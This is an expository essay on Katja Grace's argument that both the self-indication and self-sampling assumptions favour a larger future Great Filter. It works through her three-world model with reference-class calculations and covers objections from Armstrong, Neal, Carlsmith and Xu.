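# Katja Grace's argument that SSA as well as SIA implies a future Great Filter

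## The Great Filter and Grace's first argument, from SIA

The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" in the late 1990s for whatever makes it so improbable that dead matter turns into a civilisation that spreads visibly and lastingly through space. Humanity has come part of the way along that path. Its prospects depend a good deal on how much of the filter still lies ahead, which ordinary evidence doesn't settle. In March 2010 Katja Grace, then an honours student, argued that a contested rule for reasoning from one's own existence, the self-indication assumption (SIA), implies that most of the filter lies ahead. Her thesis, finished later that year, extended the conclusion to SIA's main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Both rules belong to anthropic reasoning, the study of what people may infer from the fact that they exist and find themselves where they do.

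### The dead sky

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) noted that life on Earth has moved into every niche it could reach, and expected at least some descendants of a technological species to spread in the same way to other planets, then stars, then galaxies. Most of them might prefer to stay at home, but a few colonists would be enough. By enclosing stars or turning asteroids into solar collectors, they would change how their region looks from far away. Yet simple physical processes explain the appearance of nearby stars and other galaxies very well. Apparently, none of the roughly billion trillion stars in the visible past has given rise to such an expansion.

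Hanson listed nine stages on the way to space colonisation: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple single cells, complex single cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and a colonisation explosion. A filter step is a transition that most candidates fail, and a larger step stops a larger share of them. Biologists have plausible accounts of why each past transition was not especially unlikely, and technological optimists have a plausible account of why the last one should go well. If all these accounts were right, the sky would be full of colonies, so at least one must be wrong. Evidence that life reaches our stage easily is therefore bad news about our future, because it implies that more civilisations have failed after that stage.

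Hanson showed that a step in the history of life may have been hard even if it took little time, which makes the fossil record a weak guide to the hard steps. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will nearly always fail. In the rare runs where all five open in time, the two easiest locks take about as long as usual, but the other three take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. In those runs, the 100-hour lock takes only slightly longer than the 1-hour lock. People who ask about the history of life are always looking back on a successful run, so the early appearance of life on Earth is poor evidence that life appears easily elsewhere.

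In *The Great Filter*, a write-up of a discussion at an International Astronomical Union symposium, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) still call the idea a valuable framework. They allow that several steps may be about equally hard, and that life may have many other paths that never lead to colonisation. They answer critics who think the search for aliens has barely begun by arguing that a colonisation explosion is the one thing astronomers would have noticed by now.

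### Rules for using your own existence as evidence

Grace's argument needs a rule for what to conclude from the fact that you exist. The candidate rules give different answers in the following example. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she creates one person, in room 1, and if it lands heads, she creates two people, one in room 1 and one in room 2. You wake up in a closed room, knowing the set-up but unable to see the number on the door. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

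Under SIA, you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who you could be. There are two such observers if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, so the probability of heads is 2/3.

Under SSA, you weight each possible world by the fraction of its reference class that you could be. The reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw. If it contains only the people in the rooms, you could be any of them whichever way the coin fell, so the fraction is 1 in both worlds and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Adding the experimenter to the class changes the fraction to 2/3 under heads and 1/2 under tails. This raises the probability of heads to 4/7, although nobody has learned anything new about the coin.

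Bostrom (2000) proposed SSA under that name in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* and left the proper choice of reference class for later discussion. The statistician Radford Neal considered SSA's dependence on that choice a fatal defect. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) argued that a choice of reference class expresses no belief about the world, so it should not change anyone's beliefs about it.

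Neal's replacement, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), uses no reference class. You weight each possible world by the chance that anyone in it has exactly your experiences, including all your memories. You use the fact that somebody has these memories but leave out the "indexical" fact that the somebody is you. If each person the experimenter creates has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories, the chance that someone has them is ε under tails and almost exactly 2ε under heads, so heads gets 2/3, as under SIA. Neal showed that FNC matches the combination of SSA and SIA in general, provided the universe is not so large that it probably contains exact duplicates of you.

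Suppose you now open the door and find that you are in room 1. With the people in the rooms as the reference class, SSA makes this half as likely under heads as under tails, so the probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The Doomsday Argument, which philosopher John Leslie developed from an idea of physicist Brandon Carter, applies the same reasoning to the whole human species. About 60 billion humans have been born so far. In Neal's example, ordinary evidence makes it equally likely that humanity ends after 10¹¹ people in all or that it colonises the galaxy and reaches 10¹⁴. If you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, your chance of having your particular place in the birth order is one in 10¹¹ in the short future and one in 10¹⁴ in the long one, so the probability of the long future drops from 1/2 to about one in a thousand.

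SIA undoes this because the long future contains a thousand times as many people. SIA therefore raises its odds a thousandfold, and your birth rank then lowers them by the same factor. (In the coin case, the probability of heads starts at 2/3 and returns to 1/2 when you see the door.) Bostrom gave a short proof that the cancellation is exact, crediting the idea to Dennis Dieks in 1992 and the first demonstration to Kopf and colleagues in 1994. Ken Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, gave the more intuitive reply that a long-lived race gives you a greater chance of existing.

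Bostrom leaned towards accepting the Doomsday conclusion over SIA, because he thought SIA had worse implications. He imagined physicists with two equally plausible theories left, one implying a trillion trillion observers in the universe and the other a trillion times as many. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, since the more populous theory is already a trillion times more likely. Neal was less troubled by such cases. Someone who accepted SIA in early 2010 could still regard the Doomsday Argument as answered.

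### Three worlds with three planets

In the blog post *SIA doomsday* (23 March), Grace (2010) argued that SIA gives its own reason for pessimism when combined with the Great Filter. Her model has three possible worlds, each containing three planets. Each planet can pass through three stages, which we can take to be simple life, a technological civilisation still confined to its planet, and space colonisation. Humanity is at the middle stage. In every world, exactly one planet reaches colonisation. This represents a small chance of success, since we see no one else in space but have no reason to think colonisation impossible. The worlds differ in where the other two planets fail: before any life, before intelligent life, or before colonisation.

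| World | Planets reaching simple life | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching colonisation | Total | Probability at the start | Probability after SIA and knowing our stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Middle filter | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Late filter | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

Grace starts with the three worlds equally likely. She first multiplies each world's probability by its population, counting every planet at every stage as one unit, which gives a ratio of 3:5:7. She then updates on our being at the middle stage by multiplying by the fraction of each world's planets at that stage, which is 1/3 in the early-filter world, 1/5 in the middle-filter world and 3/7 in the late-filter world. This gives 1:1:3, so the probability of the late-filter world rises from 1/3 to 3/5. The population totals cancel, so the result depends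 only on the number of planets at our stage, and counting a planet of microbes the same as a planet of people doesn't affect it.

The effect looks modest with only three planets, but Grace remarked that the 3 in the ratio would be enormous with a realistic number. If each world has *n* planets, still with a single coloniser, the ratio becomes 1:1:*n*. With a thousand planets, the late-filter world has a probability of about 99.8%. Humanity's chance of colonising space would be about two in three if the worlds had stayed equally likely, but after the update it is about 0.3%.

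The argument depends on each world having only one coloniser. Write *N* for the number of star systems, *p* for the chance that a system produces a civilisation like ours, and *q* for the chance that such a civilisation goes on to colonise space visibly. SIA favours a large *p*, because *N* × *p* is the number of civilisations at our stage. This alone does not constrain *q*. But we see no colonisers, so *N* × *p* × *q*, the expected number of visible ones, cannot be much above one. Take *N* to be 10²². If *p* is 10⁻²², we are probably alone and *q* can be as high as 1. If *p* is 10⁻¹², ten billion civilisations have reached our stage, and *q* can hardly be more than one in ten billion. Grace made this dependence explicit that November in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, where she argued that the total filter has a minimum size, so whatever shrinks the past steps must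 enlarge the future ones. If we could see colonised galaxies, there would be no such minimum, and SIA would give no reason for pessimism about our future.

A later forum post, *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, raised the objection that we know far more about ourselves than our stage of development. What we know about Earth's history, mass and chemistry is enough to pick out one planet in the observable universe, and a late-filter world contains no more copies of that planet than an early-filter world does. It is then unclear why the other civilisations should matter.

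The post's author withdrew the objection after other readers commented. The objection had compared "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth". Both take your existence on Earth as given, but it is more probable if the filter is late. Suppose there are four planets, including Earth, that one of them has life if the filter is early and all four do if it is late, and that you exist whenever Earth has life. The probability that you exist is then 1/4 if the filter is early and 1 if it is late, so your existence favors a late filter by a factor of four, even though there is only one Earth.

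### Hanson's change of mind and Armstrong's objection

This argument applied especially to Hanson, who had proposed the filter, rejected the Doomsday Argument in 1998, and accepted SIA, which blocks the Doomsday Argument. His 1998 essay had also noted that the case for a large filter did not rest on statistical arguments like Leslie's. Within days of Grace's post, he published *Very Bad News* on his blog. He went through her diagram, agreed that we probably live in the late-filter world, and wrote that he now "drastically" increased his estimate of existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He added that he had become far more eager to improve humanity's refuges. A reader replied that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had largely set the conclusion aside, because SIA, when fully applied, suggests that we live in a simulation.

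Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in the field, met Grace soon after she devised the model and told her he could see no flaw in it. He later decided he had been wrong, for two reasons.

One was time. A civilisation that arises by a fluke two thousand years after its galaxy forms and sees no aliens has no reason to suspect a filter, since it is probably just the first to arrive. One that arises after a trillion years and sees no aliens has overwhelming evidence for a filter. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, so we know we are in neither position. Armstrong concluded that we could only be one of the civilisations at our level at around our time. SIA can then make it likely that many such civilisations exist now, but once we have updated on the present, it "cannot tell us anything about the future".

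His other reason was that SIA's effect depends on the starting probabilities. He described four worlds, two with an early filter and two with a late one. Within each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations at the human level as the other. If all four worlds are equally likely to begin with, SIA raises the probability of each populous world to 1/3 and lowers that of each sparse one to 1/6, so the probability of a late filter stays at 1/2. With other starting probabilities, SIA can even improve our prospects by making an early filter more likely. In one of Armstrong's examples, it raises the probability of an early filter from 1/10 to 5/41, or about 12%.

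Grace answered in the comments. On the question of time, she accepted that we could not be a civilisation that knows it lives in another era, but thought this made no difference so long as late-filter worlds have proportionally more civilisations at our level in every era, as her simple model assumes. She needed SIA only for conclusions about the present and the past, which ordinary induction could then extend to the future. If we can work out where the filter has been, it has probably not just moved. On the starting probabilities, she said that SIA makes a late filter more likely for a world of any given size. Armstrong had cancelled this effect by making his early-filter worlds larger. One can cancel almost any inference that way. For example, if one urn holds only odd-numbered balls and another holds both odd and even ones, drawing number 17 favours the odd urn, unless one stipulates that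 somebody drew twice as many balls from the mixed urn.

I'll put the rule behind Armstrong's numbers in general form, since it shows what the two of them were disagreeing about.

Under SIA, the odds of a late filter against an early one are multiplied by the ratio of the average number of civilisations at our level in late-filter worlds to the average number in early-filter worlds. In Armstrong's equal case both averages are 1.5, so the odds don't change. In the example where an early filter becomes more likely, early-filter worlds average 5/3 civilisations and late-filter worlds 4/3. But an early filter stops most planets from reaching our level, so early-filter worlds would need many more planets to begin with to average as many civilisations as late-filter worlds. Grace has the stronger argument here, because nothing in astronomy or biology suggests that the size of a universe is related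 to the position of its filter.

The question of time is harder to settle. Armstrong replied with a universe in which life takes several billion years to start and then meets no filter, so the galaxy is now full of civilisations at about our level. SIA also makes that universe more probable, and its civilisations have good prospects. He granted that its prior probability was very low. Another commenter thought the escape a little desperate, because it needs the density of civilisations to rise sharply at almost exactly our moment. Hanson's figures support this objection. He gave a civilisation like ours at most a million years or so to start expanding, a tiny part of the galaxy's history, and any neighbour with a much longer head start should already be visible. Still, SIA multiplies the probability of such a universe by the number of civilisations in it, which could be very large. Whether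 the coincidence is improbable enough to outweigh that increase depends on a distribution over possible histories, which neither Armstrong nor the commenter supplied.

Armstrong never claimed to have refuted the argument, and he set out a version that he thought could work. In this version, SIA makes it likely that there are many civilisations at our level now. A reasonable view of cosmic history then makes it likely that there were also many in the past, and their absence from the sky implies that the filter is ahead of us. Grace had said something similar in her reply. Armstrong objected that nobody had yet justified the step from the present to the past, but he expected a proper analysis to show that SIA still raises the chance of doom, though only slightly.

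## How SSA reaches a similar conclusion, by choice of reference class

Anyone who rejects SIA, as Bostrom did, could ignore the exchange between Grace and Armstrong. To find out whether the other rules avoid SIA's conclusion, Grace (2010) applied three rules to the filter in her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, and worked out how each changes the expected risk of human extinction. She took at most one of them to be correct. According to the abstract, two of them reliably imply that people have underestimated the risk, while SSA "implies different results with some parameters". She still concluded that we must expect extinction more than we did, provided we are confident that one of the main rules is right.

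That conclusion requires SSA to favor a larger future filter, at least for the reference classes its supporters would actually use. Grace argued that it generally does in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, a summary she posted on her blog that November. SSA makes larger future filter steps and smaller past ones more likely, but it has this direct effect only on steps between stages that are at least partly in the reference class.

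The reason is that SSA favors worlds where people like us make up a larger share of the reference class. As Grace pointed out in a follow-up post, *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, that share can be large because a world contains many people like us or because it contains few others, and SSA favors both equally. For the filter, the people like us are those at our stage of development, and everyone else in the reference class is at an earlier or later stage.

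Grace described two kinds of reference class. One consists of human-like beings, from us to similar future people who have survived many existential risks. With this class, SSA makes a large filter between us and them more likely, because such a filter leaves fewer of them relative to us. SSA then has little bearing on steps before us or after the last members of the class. Grace called this "basically the Doomsday Argument". The other kind of class also includes creatures at earlier stages. With this class, SSA favours a small filter between those creatures and us, because a large one would make nearly all later observers, ourselves included, scarce compared with the creatures before it.

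### Four reference classes in three worlds

Grace's post has no figures for SSA, so the calculations below are not hers but adapt her March model. The three worlds again start out equally likely. The numbers of planets at the three successive stages are 1, 1, 1 if the filter is early; 3, 1, 1 if it is in the middle; and 3, 3, 1 if it is late. Each planet counts as one member of the reference class at each stage that the class covers. Each cell gives the fraction of the class at our stage.

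| Reference class | Early filter | Middle filter | Late filter | Odds | Probability of late filter | Humanity's chance of colonising space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our stage and later | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2:2:3 | 43% | 71% |
| Earlier stage and ours | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 2:1:2 | 40% | 73% |
| All three stages | 1/3 | 1/5 | 3/7 | 35:21:45 | 45% | 70% |
| Our stage alone | 1/1 | 1/1 | 3/3 | 1:1:1 | 33% | 78% |

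The last column is based on the assumption that a civilisation at our stage is certain to colonise space in the early-filter and middle-filter worlds, and has a one-in-three chance of doing so in the late-filter world. For comparison, the late-filter world has a probability of 60% under SIA.

If the reference class includes only those at our stage or later, SSA favours neither of the two past-filter worlds over the other, since both have one planet at our stage and one coloniser. The late-filter world has three planets at our stage and one coloniser, so a random member of the class is more likely to be someone like us. SSA therefore directly favours a larger future filter. This argument differs in one detail from Leslie's Doomsday Argument, which held the number of people with our birth rank constant and varied the number who come later, whereas the three-world model always has one coloniser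 and varies the number of civilisations like ours.

The SSA argument works whichever of the two numbers varies. Suppose all three planets certainly reach our stage, but we don't know whether all of them or only one will colonise space. Beings at our stage make up 3/6 of the reference class if all three colonise and 3/4 if only one does, which gives odds of 2:3, as in the table. This version doesn't depend on the dead sky, so someone who accepts SSA and counts future colonists in the reference class has a reason to expect a future filter before making any astronomical observations.

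Including only some of the colonists in the reference class weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If only half of them are enough like us to count, the fractions become 2/3, 2/3 and 6/7, and the probability of the late-filter world is 39% instead of 43%.

A reference class of the earlier stage and ours works differently, because it contains no future people. In the middle-filter world, three planets have simple life and only one reaches our stage, so that stage makes up a quarter of the class, against half in the other two worlds. This lowers the middle-filter world's probability from 33% to 20%. The late-filter world becomes more probable, but only because every world in the model has the same total filter. Like Grace's argument from SIA, this indirect argument depends on the observation that the sky is dead. Without that observation, an easy past would be compatible with an easy future,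 and this class would favour a world in which all three planets colonised space as much as the late-filter world.

The early-filter world gains as much as the late-filter one, which seriously limits the indirect route. No creatures exist before the step from dead matter to life, so a reference class of living things cannot count against a filter there. Many people who hope that the filter is behind us place it at this step. If they were undecided between an origin-of-life filter and a future one, a class that ends at our stage would leave them undecided.

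Including simple life in the reference class is also somewhat awkward. Population totals cancelled out under SIA, but they produce the result under SSA, so it matters whether a planet of microbes counts like a planet of people. Few people would treat themselves as a random draw from a set that is mostly bacteria. The case is easier to take seriously if the earlier stage consists of animals with some kind of experience, but then SSA bears on the step from such animals to technological civilisation and not on any earlier step.

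Including all three stages in the reference class combines the two routes. The probability of the late-filter world rises to about 45%, that of the middle-filter world falls to about 21%, and that of the early-filter world hardly changes, at about 35%. If the class includes only our stage, we could be anyone in it, so the fraction is 1 in every world and no probability changes.

The same pattern holds for any weighting of the stages. Let a planet at the earlier stage contribute *a* members to the class for every one that a planet at our stage contributes, and let a colonising planet contribute *c*. Our share is then

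- 1/(*a* + 1 + *c*) in the early-filter world,
- 1/(3*a* + 1 + *c*) in the middle-filter world,
- 1/(*a* + 1 + *c*/3) in the late-filter world.

The denominator for the late-filter world is never larger than either of the other two. So for any reference class, SSA never lowers the probability of a late filter, and it raises it if either *a* or *c* is above zero.

This result depends on an unstated assumption that a civilisation which fails to colonise space leaves no later people behind. A filter could prevent colonisation without killing anyone. Suppose that the two failed civilisations in the late-filter world live on for ages on their home planets, each adding two units of later people who can tell that they are well past our stage. If the reference class is people at our stage and later, we are now only 3/8 of the class in that world and still 1/2 in the others. The odds become 4:4:3,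 and the probability of a late filter falls to 27%, below the 33% it started with. Grace may have had other exceptions in mind when she wrote that SSA gives different results with some parameters, but this one shows that under SSA, with this reference class, later people count against a world whether or not they ever leave their planet.

### Who belongs in the class

The probability of the late-filter world in the table ranges from 33% to 45%, depending only on who belongs in the reference class. Neal objected to this kind of dependence. Joe Carlsmith's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), defends SIA over SSA and mentions Grace's filter results as an illustration. When he read her overview, Carlsmith was struck by how crisp SIA's verdicts were next to SSA's "greater muddle".

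Carlsmith complains that nobody has explained what a reference class is. Supporters of SSA don't believe that observers were actually drawn at random, so it is unclear what could make one class the right choice. Under the formal rule, his own class could consist of himself, Winston Churchill, a few distant aliens and the 47 pigs that acted in the film *Babe*.

That class is arbitrary, but Carlsmith doubts that the usual ones are much better. "Humans" sounds natural, but one could ask why the class shouldn't instead be the genus *Homo*, primates, or anything with roughly human intelligence. One might limit the class to what you could have been, which would perhaps exclude pigs. But then predictions about the cosmos would depend on a disputed question in metaphysics, and Bostrom, the main defender of SSA, seems keen to avoid such questions. In the filter case, the question would be whether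 you could have been a colonist of another star ten thousand years from now. If so, the late-filter world has a probability of 43%. If not, and if no earlier creatures count either, its probability stays at 33%.

Carlsmith thinks that SSA is most attractive with the widest reference class, which contains every observer at every moment. This class corresponds to the table's row with all three stages, which gives the highest probability of a late filter. But he finds even this class hard to justify. A reference class is supposed to include things you know you are not, so it is unclear why it should include observers but not rocks or electrons. Burock argues similarly in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that the logic of such inferences applies to any set of things subject to uncertain selection. He says that those who restrict it to observers must either hold that observers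 are metaphysically special or admit that they have no reason to favour them.

The answer changes if the reference class includes lifeless planets. All three planets in each world start out lifeless. If each planet also counts once for that stage, our share of the class becomes 1/6 with an early filter, 1/8 with a middle filter and 3/10 with a late one, which gives the late-filter world a probability of 51%. The origin of life is now a step between two stages in the class, so SSA counts against a large filter there as well. SSA as it stands does not rule this calculation out, though it is hard to believe that the risk to humanity should depend on whether we may treat ourselves as random draws from a set that includes barren planets.

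Bostrom had given part of a defence in 2000, when he limited both how narrow and how broad the reference class can be. It cannot be so narrow that it contains only observers who cannot tell themselves apart from you. In a big enough universe, a few freak observers will exist by chance and will be deluded about the constants of physics. Suppose that on one theory most observers measure the values we do and a few freaks measure something else, while on a rival theory only the freaks measure our values. Our measurements ought to favour the theory on which they are normal. But if the class contains only observers who share our evidence, then everyone in it has made our measurements on both theories, so the measurements cannot favour either one, and cosmology would become impossible.

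Very wide reference classes give strange results, which sets an upper limit on how wide the class should be. Carlsmith gives an example related to some of Bostrom's. A boulder is rolling towards a puppy that you can't reach. You have a button that would create a trillion more people, and you firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. If those people would belong to your reference class, SSA implies that you should expect the boulder to swerve, because otherwise you would be an extremely early and atypical member of the class. The reasoning is the same as in the Doomsday Argument, where the predicted event is a catastrophe instead of a swerve.

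Bostrom avoided such results by putting early and late observers in separate classes when the difference between them is relevant to the question. He defined a class as the observers who are "relevantly similar" to you, left room for different definitions between the two limits, and hoped that later work would narrow them down. In the three-world model, this separation would exclude the colonists from our class and remove the direct argument for a late filter. His lower limit doesn't require including them, because a class of everyone at our stage, on any planet, already contains many beings whose memories and measurements differ from ours.

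Carlsmith objects that Bostrom redraws reference classes to get the answers he wants, and that the method fails even by Bostrom's own standards. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a red jacket if it lands heads, or one in red and a million in blue if it lands tails. You wake in the dark, the lights come on, and you see that your jacket is red. If the reference class includes everyone, SSA makes heads almost certain. Bostrom would keep the probability of heads at 1/2 by narrowing the class, once the lights are on, to people who know that their jackets are red. In a second version, there are a million people either way, all in red after heads but only one in red after tails. A red jacket should then be strong evidence for heads, and Bostrom's position on freak observers commits him to agreeing, but the narrowed class again gives 1/2.

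A class limited to our own stage faces the same difficulty. Imagine two worlds with four inhabited planets each. In one, three planets have civilisations like ours and one has only animals, while in the other the numbers are reversed. If the jacket case is a good guide, finding ourselves in a civilisation favours the first world by three to one, and that world has the smaller filter before our stage. A class that leaves out the animals misses this evidence. A defender of SSA can reply that jackets are superficial, whereas an animal that cannot ask how the world is arranged differs from us in a relevant way. This reply is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about animals that does not follow from SSA.

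Bostrom's more general answer, as Carlsmith reports it, is that reference classes are no more problematic than the prior probabilities every Bayesian needs. Reasonable people may start from different priors and still agree once the evidence is strong. Likewise, some anthropic conclusions hold for almost any reasonable reference class, and we can trust those more than conclusions that need a special one. Carlsmith grants that the comparison helps, but he thinks it is a serious drawback that the theory needs a second subjective ingredient with no account of what it represents.

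Grace's result does better on Bostrom's test than the ordinary Doomsday Argument, which fails if the reference class excludes future people. As long as failed civilisations leave few people behind, SSA raises the probability of a late filter above its original one in three if the reference class includes the creatures before us, the people after us, or both.

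## How far the principles agree

SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday Argument but not the version that SSA draws from the Great Filter. Grace explains why in her follow-up post on the "two dimensional" Doomsday Argument. SIA gives the same result as applying SSA and then multiplying each world's probability by its total population, counting both the people you could be and everyone else in the reference class. The effect of that multiplication depends on which group varies in size. If only the number of other people varies, as in the ordinary Doomsday Argument, the multiplication exactly cancels the shift from SSA.

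The result is different if the number of people in your situation varies between worlds. For example, one world might contain one person in your situation and a second, equally likely world might contain nine, with one other person in each. SSA favours the second world by nine to five, because people in your situation make up 9/10 of its population and 1/2 of the first world's. SIA also favours the second world for having five times as many people, which raises the odds to nine to one.

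Grace thought such situations were fairly uncommon, because we usually know more about the present population than about the future one. The filter involves both kinds of variation, since we don't know how many civilisations on other planets have reached our level or how many have gone further. The principles could agree or disagree in a mixed case like this, but the three-world model separates the two kinds of variation neatly.

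With all three stages in the reference class, SSA gives the early-filter, middle-filter and late-filter worlds odds of 35:21:45. Multiplying these odds by the worlds' populations, which are in the ratio 3:5:7, gives 1:1:3, the same odds as under SIA. The early-filter and middle-filter worlds differ only in how many planets have simple life, so SIA exactly cancels SSA's preference for the early filter. The middle-filter and late-filter worlds differ only in how many planets are at our stage. Between these two, SSA favours the late filter by 15 to 7, and SIA increases this to 3 to 1.

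Every other reference class in the model also gives 1:1:3 once its own population totals are multiplied in. Neal had proved more generally that the choice of class doesn't affect the result when SSA is combined with SIA, provided the class includes everyone who could have made your observations. SSA divides by the size of the class and SIA multiplies by it, so the two cancel.

### The size of the shifts

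Grace argued that both principles shift belief towards a future filter, and noted that they differ on how far. The figures below are a new calculation of that difference, using her model with a thousand planets in each world instead of three, but still one coloniser. For SSA, the reference class covers all three stages. The last column adds a fourth, equally likely world, which matches the late-filter world except that nobody colonises space.

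| Rule | Probability of late-filter world | Humanity's chance of colonising space | The same chance with the fourth world added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anthropic update | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| SIA | 99.8% | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| SSA, one observer per planet at each stage | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| SSA, a billion observers on the colonising planet | 99.8% | 0.3% | 6 in a billion |

If each planet has one observer, SSA favours a late filter much less strongly than SIA does. In the late-filter world, a thousand planets are at our stage and another thousand have simple life, so observers at our stage make up about half of the reference class. In the early-filter world they make up a third, so SSA favours the late filter by only about three to two.

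A colonising civilisation would presumably have far more people than a single planet like ours. If it has a billion observers for every one elsewhere, the colonists make up nearly the whole population of each of the three original worlds. The worlds' total populations are then almost equal, so multiplying by them changes almost nothing and SSA agrees with SIA.

SSA and SIA no longer agree once the number of colonisers can vary. The fourth world has as many civilisations at our stage as the late-filter world, so SIA favours neither. SSA favours the fourth world by about 500,000 to 1, because people at our stage make up half of its population but only a millionth of the late-filter world's. SSA adds the ordinary Doomsday Argument to the argument from the empty sky, and if the future population is large enough, the Doomsday Argument accounts for most of the shift in probability.

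SIA's shift can be very large too. Mark Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, quotes a 2010 passage in which Grace imagines someone who thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead. This person otherwise expects a future filter of at most one order of magnitude, stopping no more than nine civilisations in ten. Grace wrote that SIA would still leave them "fairly confident in the large future filter".

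If there are 10²² star systems and one coloniser, half of the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, is a factor of 10¹¹. If that much lies ahead, 10¹¹ civilisations reach our stage, compared with at most ten on the person's preferred view. SIA therefore multiplies the odds by at least ten billion, which turns one in a billion into ten to one in favour.

Xu gives an example with a less lopsided starting point. Suppose that a star's chance of producing a civilisation like ours, times that civilisation's chance of expanding, is 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose also that the first chance is equally likely to have any order of magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. SIA makes each order of magnitude ten times as probable as the one below, so the highest gets about 90% of the probability. In that range, a civilisation like ours has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of expanding. These results are hard to reconcile with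 Armstrong's guess, in *SIA won't doom you*, that the effect would be minor, unless his doubts about timing remove most of it.

### Neal's result with FNC

Neal had published similar results under FNC four years before Grace's thesis, and she credited him. In his model, someone with your memories is more likely to exist if intelligent life arises easily. But if it arises easily elsewhere too, another species may settle Earth before humans evolve, or make itself known to us, and then nobody would have your memories of seeing no sign of aliens.

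Neal writes *p* for the chance that a person with your memories arises if no other species interferes, and assumes that other intelligent species become more common in proportion to *p*. A second factor, *f*, covers how readily such species survive, travel and make contact. A constant *V* measures how much opportunity they have had to do so. The expected number of interfering species is *fpV*, and the chance that someone like you exists is

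*p* × exp(−*fpV*).

For a given *f*, this is greatest when *fpV* = 1. FNC therefore favours easy life only up to the point where we should expect about one species to have interfered. Beyond that point, a larger *p* makes your existence less likely unless *f* is smaller.

Neal then tracked one component of *f*, such as a technological civilisation's chance of not destroying itself. Its average started at 0.111 and fell to 0.097 when *V* was 0.1, 0.093 when *V* was 1, and 0.089 when *V* was 10. The average didn't change if other species could have no effect on us (*V* = 0). Neal found the result "disturbing" but thought FNC unlikely to produce pessimism as extreme as the Doomsday Argument's.

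Neal's fall from 0.111 to 0.089 looks mild next to Grace's figures partly because he was following a single component of *f* with a narrow range of plausible values. His assumptions imply that *f* as a whole falls roughly twentyfold when *V* is 10, with the fall spread over all its components. Not all of this is bad news for us, since *f* also falls if civilisations seldom want to take over inhabited planets. His starting range for *f* also covered only about three orders of magnitude, which is too narrow to include the enormous future filters that SIA implies in Grace's example.

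### Updating without choosing a principle

In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, Grace argued that nobody has to settle the anthropic dispute before expecting larger filters ahead.

You can make the step precise by averaging the rules' results, weighted by how much you believe each rule. If at least one rule you take seriously raises the probability of a late filter and none lowers it, the average must go up. For the original three planets, if you give SIA 20% of your confidence, SSA with all three stages 30%, and rules that change nothing the remaining 50%, the probability of the late-filter world rises from 33% to 42%.

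So the step is valid, but it settles little about the size of the update. With a thousand planets, someone who gives SIA a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise sees no reason to update, ends up at 40% rather than 99.8%. The person with the one-in-a-billion prior ends up at about 9% with the same 10% credence in SIA. That is a huge increase, but nearly all of it comes from SIA, which is disputed, and the result can't go much above their confidence in it.

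The condition that no rule lowers the probability can also fail. In the earlier example where failed civilisations survive for a long time at home, SSA with a reference class of our stage and later lowers the probability of a late filter to 27%, while SIA still gives 60%. Someone unsure which of these two rules is right should raise their estimate only if they give SIA more than about a 19% chance. This requires weighing the principles against each other, which Grace's step was meant to avoid.

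### If most people like us are simulated

Xu, who wrote the piece after interviewing Carl Shulman, thinks Grace misapplied SIA by leaving out most of the observers who could be us. Grace assumes that people who seem to be at our stage exist only on planets that have not yet colonised space. But a mature civilisation might also run simulations of younger ones, and the simulated people would have experiences like ours. Bostrom argued that we are almost certainly in such a simulation unless almost no civilisations survive long enough to run them, or almost none of the survivors choose to run many.

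SIA counts heavily against both of those exceptions, because each leaves far fewer people in our apparent position. Xu supposes that a civilisation which spreads between galaxies creates a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as there would be if civilisations were common but always failed. On that assumption, SIA favours expansion with simulations by a trillion to one. Even if the chance that simulated people would be conscious is only one in a million, the odds are still a million to one. Anyone who has already let SIA overturn a one-in-a-billion prior about the filter can't easily object to the same reasoning here.

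The number of simulated people is highest when colonists control nearly all the resources within reach, which takes roughly one expanding civilisation in each region of space that a single civilisation could affect. It makes little difference to SIA whether civilisations are rare and usually succeed, or common and usually fail, as long as enough of them expand. Xu concludes that SIA makes it likely that we are simulated, but doesn't strongly imply anything about how much of the filter an unsimulated civilisation at our stage still faces.

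I think this succeeds against Grace's conclusion as a claim about civilisations in general, though it is less comforting about our own.

If we assume that we are not simulated, we can leave simulated people out of the count, and SIA favours a late filter as strongly as before. If we are simulated, our future may still be short, because a detailed simulation of a galaxy full of colonists would take far more computation than one of a single planet. Most simulations of people like us would then stop before anyone in them reached another star.

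The other rules don't avoid the problem entirely. SSA with a reference class of all observers also favours worlds with many simulated people like us, because they increase our share of that class. Xu points out a different difficulty with FNC, which works only if nobody else has exactly your memories but favours worlds with so many people that somebody else probably does. Neither Xu nor Shulman endorses SIA, and both prefer Armstrong's later approach, which addresses what to do in such cases rather than what to believe.

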